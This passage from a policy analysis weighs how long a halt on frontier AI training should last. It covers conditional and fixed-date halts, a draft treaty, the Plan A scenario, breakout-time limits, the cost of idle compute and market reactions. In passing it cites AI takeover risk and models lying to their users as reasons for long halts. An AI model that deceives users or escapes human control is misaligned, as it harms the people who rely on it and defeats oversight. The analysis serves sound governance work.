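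This reply is convincing only if somebody has the power to extend the halt and is willing to use it. Nobody had that power over the labs in 2023, and the agency in Amodei's proposal would need a law to grant it. Even with such a law, people tend to plan around the first length announced. A developer who has told investors that training will resume after 90 days will treat an extension as a broken promise, and so may the politicians who approved the halt.

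Legislators would therefore do well to add up the time the work needs before choosing a round number. In the invented example above, access, two rounds of testing, a repair and a decision took 94 days. Rounding this down to 90 would leave officials three days for a decision that needed seven, so they would have to decide in a hurry or extend the halt just as the results arrived.

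## The case for long halts that end when conditions are met

Legislators can calculate how long a halt should last only if somebody can estimate how long the necessary work will take. Testers know roughly how long it takes to examine one model, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to control an AI system far more capable than people. If an authority halts training because of the danger from such a system and sets an end date two years away, reaching that date will not show whether the danger has passed. Supporters of long halts therefore want training to stay stopped until a condition is met, such as researchers having safeguards that work or most experts agreeing that the risk is low enough.

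Suppose, using invented figures, that the safety problem is equally likely to be solved in 2 years, in 6 years, in 15 years or never. A five-year halt would last three years too long in the first case and end too soon in the others. A ten-year halt would last eight years too long in the first case and four years too long in the second, and would still end too soon in the other two. A halt tied to a condition that tracked the danger perfectly would end at the right moment in the first three cases and never end in the fourth. When the uncertainty is only a few weeks, as in the investigation of a single model, a date that officials can extend works almost as well.

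### A treaty with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that follows this reasoning. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before people know how to do so safely. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors both approved them in writing.

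The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, which a halt of a few weeks could safely allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a compute limit effectively loosens by about 20% in two months and a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no approval, could then produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of progress.

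Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. Their main reason is that alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, is probably difficult, and it is hard to be confident that a solution works. They point out that developers haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to their users. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, they expect governments to need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the power that AI could give to a few people. World leaders could shorten the halt later.

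One objection to a long halt is that AI could do much of the alignment research itself, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at this research, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to build. How long a halt should last probably depends more on this disagreement than on any other. If AI could do decades of safety research in months, a year or two might be enough. But people would still have to check the results, and checking work from a system they don't trust could take up most of the halt.

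The halt would end when conditions around AI development were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of solving problems, and that experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the balance of power. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, so two governments could disagree about whether the same research was good enough.

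The treaty would have unlimited duration, but some of its articles set shorter periods. Governments would review it after three years and every three years after that, though the drafters think governments may need to meet more often. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the compute thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body could also pause a monitored training run that showed worrying behaviour. The pause would last until the body judged the run safe, with no maximum length.

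Under these rules, either government could block a loosening of the original limits, but either could also end an emergency tightening after 30 days. A government whose companies were ahead might well end the tightening.

How long a halt can last also depends on which countries join. If the United States paused alone, it would soon use up its lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt lasting decades therefore needs nearly every country that could build frontier AI, and the drafters concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

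### Plan A and the years to 2040

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a policy proposal called Plan A, AI becomes much more capable before the pause. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and companies make all their AI research public. From 2030 to 2035, developers may build systems no more capable than top human experts. They then stop until 2040 while researchers work on alignment and safety. In their post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

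The scenario is weak evidence that five years is the right length for a pause. The group calls Plan A a recommendation, but it chose a specific timeline because a concrete story needs one. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries the time they need to become confident that their systems are safe. That seems closer to a pause that ends when a condition is met than to one with a fixed end date.

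People would have very capable AI throughout this pause. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still grow extremely fast and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A pause may be easier to sustain when AI already produces so much wealth, but it is also easier to break, because anyone who cheats starts with more capable AI and has less far to go. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

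*Executive summary*, an online digest of Plan A, raises two objections to a complete, open-ended pause. The first is that the pause would probably fall apart within a few years or decades, after which the race might resume in worse political conditions. The second is that it couldn't stop every secret project, and the risk of one succeeding would grow with time. The first objection is weaker if safety research needs only a few decades. The second also applies to Plan A's own pause, although that pause is shorter and open research should make secret projects easier to notice.

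Lifland, one of Plan A's creators, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. A slowdown that long would probably need an international deal. The group proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The pause would become a long one only if China joined it. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

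Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, make a more modest proposal on behalf of the same group. Starting in January 2027, companies would spend at most 15% of their compute on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a longer-lasting agreement. Their "many years" is still a judgement about unsolved research that nobody can test until the research succeeds or fails.

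### Choosing a condition

How well a conditional halt works depends on how good the condition is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four criteria for judging a condition. Accuracy means the condition reflects whether people have dealt with the risks, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. Verifiability means everyone can tell, from evidence they all trust, when the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a country keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Precedent means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

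Finke imagines a compute limit that NATO's members and China have agreed to, and ranks accuracy first among the criteria, followed by sovereignty, verifiability, and precedent. This ranking depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would give accuracy less weight. The table gives Finke's ratings.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
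|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
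| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke doesn't add up the ratings, but a rough tally shows how much the ranking matters. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and all weights are equal, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, one more than any other fully rated condition. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, and the time limit gets 19. A fixed date is a poor choice for governments that mainly want to know whether the danger has passed, though it suits those that mainly want a clear, familiar rule.

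An expert council could judge preparedness in two ways. Governments could ask it for the overall chance that unrestricted development would cause a catastrophe within, say, 25 years. But they may disagree with the council about how to weigh unemployment against extinction, or how cautious to be, and resent having to obey its answer. They could instead ask whether researchers had solved particular problems, such as proving mathematically that an AI system won't produce harmful output. Those questions are easier to settle, but the list might omit an important problem.

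Governments have little experience with conditions of either kind. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Some had fixed terms, such as the 15 years of START, a 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Others had no end date but let countries withdraw. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, officially had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2002, 30 years after signing it.

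The lack of precedent may be partly because nobody expected research to make nuclear weapons safe, so the negotiators of these treaties had no finding to wait for. An AI halt of this kind is supposed to end once research succeeds, so an exit condition is more natural, but negotiators have no earlier treaty to copy.

### Five years first, conditions later

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely relax it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments still couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they settled on binding limits, although the AI agreement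 would set the limits first and the exit conditions later.

With this design, negotiators could stop training without first settling the hardest question. Its weak point is that an extension at the end of the fifth year needs agreement, so a government that wants to resume training could reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. Finke also doesn't explain why the first period should be five years instead of three or ten.

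The proposal gives an explicit calculation for another of its numbers, the four months' notice a country must give before withdrawing after extraordinary events. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took only about four, so Finke chooses four.

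This leaves no allowance for late discovery. If construction takes B months and the members notice it after d months, the notice period N has to satisfy

N ≤ B − d.

If B is four months and d is one, only three months remain, so a four-month notice period would free the members a month late. They might still stay ahead, because the newcomer would have to train a model after finishing the building.

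Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. Scher and colleagues want 12 months because they have the opposite aim. Under their proposal, a departing country would spend the year handing over its large chip clusters or putting them permanently out of use, so that it could not race after leaving. A short notice period also weakens the promise of a long halt. Under Finke's rule, if events give a rival grounds to leave, other countries can count on its compliance for only four more months.

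### Limits set by breakout time

During a long halt, some authority has to decide how capable AI may be. One proposal borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones, such as AI that could take control from humans or help someone start a pandemic. The authority would set the capability limit low enough to keep this time above a chosen minimum.

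If a breakout takes 12 months and other countries notice it after seven, they have five months to respond. Supporters of the proposal suggest aiming for a breakout time of two to three years, so that governments still have about a year even if that estimate is much too high. A wide margin makes sense because progress is likely to speed up as better models help build their successors.

The authority could lengthen breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or by reducing the number of chips each developer may hold. It would also have to respond to new discoveries. If a leaked method made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order developers to delete their most capable model and return to an earlier one.

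Breakout time mainly determines how strict a halt should be, but it could also be a condition for relaxing one, since governments that learned to detect and respond to breaches faster could safely allow more. However, nobody can measure breakout time directly. Some people think AI is only one or two years from improving itself without human help. If they are right, requiring a breakout time of at least two to three years would rule out models already in use, and companies would have to destroy them.

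Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running under supervision, and they accept a shorter breakout time as a result. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the use of safe AI. The supervised approach also depends on monitoring, and *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that enforcement is reliable only for training runs that need at least roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, assuming nobody actively hides them.

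### Conditions that nobody meets or somebody games

A condition may keep a halt going after the danger has passed. Experts may never reach a consensus about superintelligence, and a country that benefits from the halt may refuse to acknowledge a consensus if they do. Finke warns that if the halt can end only when a particular country joins a global AI project, that country can prolong the halt by staying out. Supporters can fairly answer that a halt should last as long as the danger, but a badly worded condition may require proof that nobody could provide even for a safe system. Regular reviews, like the three-yearly conferences in Scher and colleagues' draft, would at least give governments a chance to correct the wording.

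Companies that stand to gain from ending a halt will also try to satisfy the letter of its condition. Even a test run in good faith can give a misleading result. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had lifted a halt after the first result would have been wrong about the safeguards. People who want a halt to continue can manipulate its conditions too. If it could end only after a period without AI-related incidents, they could cause one.

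Some governments may not join if they can't see a way out. Finke expects governments' views on AI to change faster than their views on most subjects, and thinks a country that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Scher and colleagues would let a country leave, but it would lose most of its AI hardware and could still face sabotage or military attack if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Many governments that would refuse those terms might accept a five-year agreement with a vote at the end. This is probably the best argument for putting a date in a long agreement, even though the date is a poor measure of danger.

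### Preparing for a known expiry date

Finke warns that if developers are confident governments won't renew a halt with a fixed end date, they can use the time before it expires to prepare for a burst of development. They could buy chips, collect data and test new methods on small models, then all start large training runs on the first permitted day. Companies would also know when to lobby against renewal.

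The burst could be large after a long halt. If a five-year agreement limited only compute, and training methods kept improving threefold each year, a training run at the end would achieve as much as a run with about 240 times as much compute at the start. Safety researchers would then face a big jump in capability without having studied the systems in between. Governments could also restrict the preparations, but Finke points out that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. A two-week halt largely avoids the problem because developers have little time to prepare.

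Ending the halt on a condition makes the date harder to predict, so developers are less able to plan around it. But a company that expected an expert council to approve resumption next spring would still start buying chips in the autumn. Finke would raise the compute limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. Each jump in compute would then be smaller, whether a date or a finding triggered it, and researchers could examine the models from one step before governments allowed the next.

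## The case that no useful length can hold: idle compute and rivals

The cases for short, medium and long halts all assume that developers and governments would keep to a halt until it ended. Sceptics doubt this. They think a halt short enough for people to tolerate will achieve nothing, and one long enough to matter will collapse because developers will break it or politicians will repeal it.

Let L be the shortest length at which a halt does its job, and M the longest that the people affected will tolerate. A halt of D days can succeed only if

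L ≤ D ≤ M.

Sceptics claim that M is always smaller than L, so no value of D works, but both numbers depend on the halt's scope and purpose. Examining one suspicious checkpoint may take a few weeks, and OpenAI tolerated a hold of at least three weeks on its largest planned RL run. Learning to control superintelligence may take decades, and no company or country has accepted a halt nearly that long. Their argument is therefore much stronger against long, broad halts than against short, narrow ones.

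### What the sceptics say

Few people state the whole dilemma. Häggström's complaint that 14 days is absurdly short is part of the first half, that a short halt is too short to be useful. Most executives and politicians argue the second half, that a longer halt would not hold.

Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because AI will bring great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on whether a halt could last, since the other two are reasons not to want one. Amodei also writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, so he evidently thinks one company could halt by itself.

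In June, Anthropic had described the problem of rivals in a report on AI that improves itself. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the report's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The company also pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein agrees and adds that a global pause can't be achieved without China, which Anthropic's report never mentions.

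President Trump sees AI mainly as a race. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September he dismissed the latest safety warnings as being about "things that won't happen" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected calls for an emergency moratorium. He said he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", but he didn't want Congress to rush into rules it doesn't yet understand.

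David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, told the companies to slow down by themselves. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the leading developers "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected that they were asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, with an approval process. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying "I think this is becoming a panic" about the wider alarm.

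Sacks is right that the law doesn't stop a company from slowing down. But if companies followed his advice, each would stop alone without being sure that the others had stopped too, and that kind of halt is the least likely to last. This would be a serious problem in an emergency, though it matters little to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### The cost of an idle gigawatt

Critics of long halts often point to the expensive chips that would sit unused. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt of power, so one gigawatt of servers is a convenient unit for working out the cost.

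Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI also found that, for recent chip designs, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the last known frontier model trained on it.

The table assumes that the site is new, the owner borrowed the full $44 billion, and all the chips sit idle during the halt. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

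| Cost | Assumption | Per day | 14 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of computing hardware | $30 billion, lost evenly over 4 years | 20.5 | 288 | 1,849 | 3,699 |
| Depreciation of buildings and other equipment | $14 billion, lost evenly over 15 years | 2.6 | 36 | 230 | 460 |
| Finance | 7% a year on $44 billion | 8.4 | 118 | 759 | 1,519 |
| Fixed power charges | Half the normal electricity bill | 0.8 | 11 | 73 | 146 |
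| Total | | 32.4 | 453 | 2,912 | 5,824 |

The 15-year life of the buildings is a guess. The 7% interest rate lies between the 5.75% and 8.5% that lenders charge on most of the debt behind Anthropic's newest chips. The electricity bill is based on the inputs to Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site: a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. These give a bill of $1.62 million a day in normal operation. Nobody publishes how much of such a bill is fixed, so assuming half is another guess, but it hardly affects the total because switching off every server would save the owner less than $1 million a day.

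Chip lifetime matters far more. Epoch AI's model, which also includes maintenance, staff and taxes, gives a yearly cost of about $13 billion ($36 million a day) if the computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion ($19 million a day) if it lasts seven. The table's $32 million a day is between the two. Four years is arguably too short a lifetime, since chips too old for frontier training can still serve customers.

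The capital cost is also uncertain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and one of $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. With the other assumptions unchanged, that range gives a daily cost of $26 million to $44 million. The estimates may differ partly because people count a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's own figure falls to around $30 billion when the gigawatt includes power for cooling and other overheads.

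Most of these costs would exist without a halt, because the owner has already bought the chips and they become outdated whether or not anyone uses them. A halt takes away the work the chips would have done, so the table is an estimate of what that work cost to provide, which may be less than it was worth. The estimate also leaves out salaries, the revenue a developer loses when its next model is late, and any lead it loses to rivals.

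### How much of the compute would sit idle

The table shows the worst case, in which every chip stops. Developers also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the actual cost depends on how much of this work the halt covers and how much the permitted work can expand to use the idle chips.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serve customers and most of the rest to research and development (R&D), according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers.

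R&D includes much more than training models for release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models. These estimates have wide error bars, and the shares may have changed as RL runs have grown.

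Applying these shares to Anthropic's latest spending gives a dollar estimate of the compute a halt would idle. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, or $107 million a day. If two-thirds of that is R&D, halting all R&D would idle about $71 million of compute a day, or $6.4 billion over 90 days. If the halt covered only final training runs, and those took 10% to 23% of R&D compute, it would idle between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion over 90 days.

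Whoever drafts the order can therefore change its cost by a factor of four to ten by how they define "training". But the cheaper definition weakens the halt, because it lets a developer keep running the experiments that make the next model better.

Some of the chips stopped by a halt could serve customers instead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A company paying extra for compute can use any chips that a halt frees.

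If every frontier developer stopped at once, selling the spare capacity would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If R&D takes up to two-thirds of their share, halting all of it would free at most a third of the world total and increase the supply for everything else by up to half. Goldstein puts the growth of AI computing capacity at more than 300% a year, a rate at which supply grows by half in under four months. Customers could therefore probably absorb the extra capacity in time, though rental prices would fall. In a two-week halt, most companies would hardly have begun to move work onto it.

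Safety research could use some of the remaining compute. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* quotes Amodei as wanting to use the time gained to understand models' inner workings, tighten security and build models whose alignment developers can trust more. Larsen and Dean, who propose capping capabilities work at 15% of compute, also assume that companies can find other uses for most of their chips. It is unknown how much compute safety research can absorb at short notice. Much of it needs skilled people and good ideas more than chips, and some involves training models, which the halt might forbid.

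If c is the daily cost of the stopped compute and r is the share of that cost that other work recovers, the net cost of a halt of D days is

c × D × (1 − r).

A one-gigawatt site that recovered 70% of its costs would lose about $870 million in a 90-day halt, compared with $2.9 billion if it recovered nothing. In a 14-day halt, with little time to find other work, it might recover only 20% and lose about $360 million. The average cost per day should therefore fall as a halt goes on, which weakens the claim that money alone makes long halts impossible.

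### Payments that continue during a halt

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The cost of unused chips therefore falls on whoever must keep paying under the contract, usually the developer.

Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in future years, according to Herrera and Kahn in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). It must pay much of that even if it doesn't use the computing. Leases on chips bring the total to as much as $750 billion. But its customers can often cut their spending or leave with little or no notice.

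Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one of these leases, for which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt, so the investors could lose money if the payments stopped. If the debt were repaid evenly over the lease, the principal alone would come to about $19 million a day, close to the $20.5 million of hardware depreciation in the table.

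If Anthropic defaulted, the chip designer Broadcom would have to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection, which is partly why they charge 8.5%. Other companies have borrowed a further $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's use, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

Other contracts can be ended, but only after a notice period. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $41 million a day, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic couldn't avoid any of these payments during a halt of 14 or 90 days. In a 180-day halt, it could give notice on the first day and save about $3.7 billion over the last 90 days.

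If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips, it would have no claim on them when training resumed. They would go back to SpaceX, which also develops AI models and says, in a filing quoted by Willison (2026), that it can use the same computing resources for its own systems. If the halt didn't cover SpaceX, Anthropic would be handing chips to a competitor, so it would probably keep paying.

Idle compute would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company has $131 billion on hand. At the third quarter's rate of spending, a 180-day halt would idle $12.9 billion of R&D compute, about a tenth of that, even if none of the chips were used for anything else. The proportion would be higher in a later halt, because Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A smaller developer with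 less cash could be in trouble much sooner. But for the richest developers, what rivals do during a halt of a few months is a bigger problem than the cost of idle chips.

### Who would press for the halt to end

Shareholders would probably press hardest to end a halt. Anthropic told future investors in its filing that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. An investor who believed that would see a long halt as a threat to the whole investment, regardless of what the idle chips cost per day.

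Lenders mainly want the lease payments to arrive, and a developer can keep making those from cash and sales of its existing models. A two-week halt shouldn't worry them much, but a halt of several months might if customers began to leave. Broadcom and Google would then have their own reasons to lobby for an end to it.

Customers may benefit early in a halt because more chips are available to serve them. They turn against it when a developer outside the halt releases a better model. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, so these customers can switch without filing a complaint or waiting for a contract to expire.

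Rivals not covered by the halt gain for as long as it lasts, so they have no reason to want it to end. Their progress makes everyone else impatient. A covered developer can tell officials that the order is sending its customers to a competitor without reducing the danger, and this argument gets stronger every month. A government worried about China will be especially receptive to it.

Each of these groups can estimate what another month of the halt would cost it. The halt protects far more people, but most of them will never know whether it prevented anything, so officials deciding whether to extend it will hear much more from these groups than from the people it protects.

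### How markets and governments reacted in 2026

Chip shares fell on Monday 14 September, the first day of American trading after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Nvidia lost 3.4%, or about $177 billion in market value, while the chip-equipment maker ASML lost 7.3% and the French supplier Soitec 12.6%. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, said investors were asking whether a push for safety would reduce capital spending or slow its growth.

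Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that other technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, rose as investors began to distinguish companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. The tech-heavy Nasdaq index fell by only about half a percent. Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to shift money between companies in the industry more than to destroy it.

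One day's prices are weak evidence, and Nvidia had already fallen by about 5% in the four trading days before the essay could have affected its price. Investors were also reacting to a call for slower progress, not an order to stop. But the pattern fits the calculations above, because a cloud company with long contracts still collects payments during a halt, while a chipmaker depends on new sales.

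The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (2026) found analysts fairly calm. Billy Leung of Global X thought slower research could help the industry by shifting money towards earning revenue from existing models. Gary Tan of Allspring doubted that other companies would accept the present ranking and slow down. If Tan is right, the companies just behind the leaders will be the hardest to bring into a halt, because it would keep them from catching up.

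Basu found it almost unimaginable that Washington would agree on federal AI rules in 2026, and probably until early 2029. Any serious restriction would need to survive Trump's veto. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, however, wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

Politicians' positions didn't always follow party lines. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate and Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". A leading Republican and a leading Democrat in the Senate were working on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Opinion could shift quickly after a serious incident, which would help start a halt, but a long halt would have to survive opinion shifting back just as quickly once the news moved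 on.

China's foreign ministry called the American warnings "fearmongering", and White reports that the country has no plans to slow its AI development. But the head of China's Ministry of State Security described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party, partly because of cyberattacks. Amodei notes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is far less than an agreement to halt, but the two governments would need something like it to arrange a shared halt quickly.

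### Shared halts, narrow halts and compensation

Supporters of halts respond to the rivals problem by proposing that rivals halt too. Anthropic's June report concluded that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Those terms should raise M considerably, because a company that stops would no longer expect to fall behind its rivals.

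A halt would still cost developers money, because with all their spare chips on the market at once, each would recover less by renting them out. Companies hoping to catch up would lose that chance for as long as the halt lasted. Sacks's remark about a cartel has some force if the companies arrange the halt among themselves. A government order would probably avoid that problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement. Sacks also opposes an approval regime, so his position leaves only halts that each company chooses on its own.

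Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. But a month later the company unilaterally postponed its next pretraining run, so fear of rivals evidently doesn't prevent every short halt by a single company.

Limiting the halt to a single run helps with both halves of the dilemma. Investigating one run takes less time, which reduces L, and the developer can keep selling its current models and working on others, which raises M. It doesn't help when the danger comes from the general level of capability, because many equally dangerous runs would continue.

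Governments could also compensate developers for part of their losses during a halt. Full compensation for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $450 million for 14 days, on the assumptions in the table, and paying only for idle chips would cost less. The money could come from a fund that all frontier developers paid into, so that those still training would help compensate the one that had stopped. Compensation would also make developers less afraid to report an alarming test result. But the payment would have to stay below the real loss, or a developer whose run was going badly might welcome a halt.

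## How long training runs last and what a halt does to them

How much a halt hurts a developer, and how much time it gains for everyone else, depends on how far it sets back the next model. Comparing the halt with the length of a training run is an incomplete measure of that setback, because developers also do a lot of work outside their main run. By that measure, a 14-day halt is a brief interruption to a 100-day run, while a 180-day halt lasts longer than the whole run.

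### How long recent runs took

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable AI models with the number of days each one trained. The table shows some of the language models from that list.

| Model | Developer | Published | Days of training | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
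| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

Only the last two rows are recent enough to be useful evidence of current practice. Even the newest entry is well over a year old, so the list includes none of the leading models of 2026. A longer run does not always use more compute. EXAONE 4.0 trained for six weeks longer than Grok 3 on less than 1% of the compute, presumably because LG used far fewer chips.

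In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models published since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). If that trend continued from Grok 3's 90 days, a frontier run would take about 165 days at the end of 2026. However, the largest runs in the table did not get longer in the two years between GPT-4 and Grok 3, although the trend would have nearly doubled their length. Their compute grew about 17-fold because developers used more and faster chips. A frontier pretraining run today could plausibly take three to six months.

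The length of RL training is harder to measure. The longest RL runs on Epoch AI's list are old ones for game-playing systems, such as OpenAI Five (296 days) and DeepMind's AlphaStar (44 days), both from 2019. OpenAI's engineers kept changing OpenAI Five as it trained. When they retrained it from scratch with the finished code, it needed only a fifth of the training to beat the original in 98% of games. Most of the 296 days therefore went on working out how to train the system. RL runs for today's language models often have no planned end date to compare a halt with, because developers use test results to decide when to stop.

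### Why a run should rarely last longer than a year

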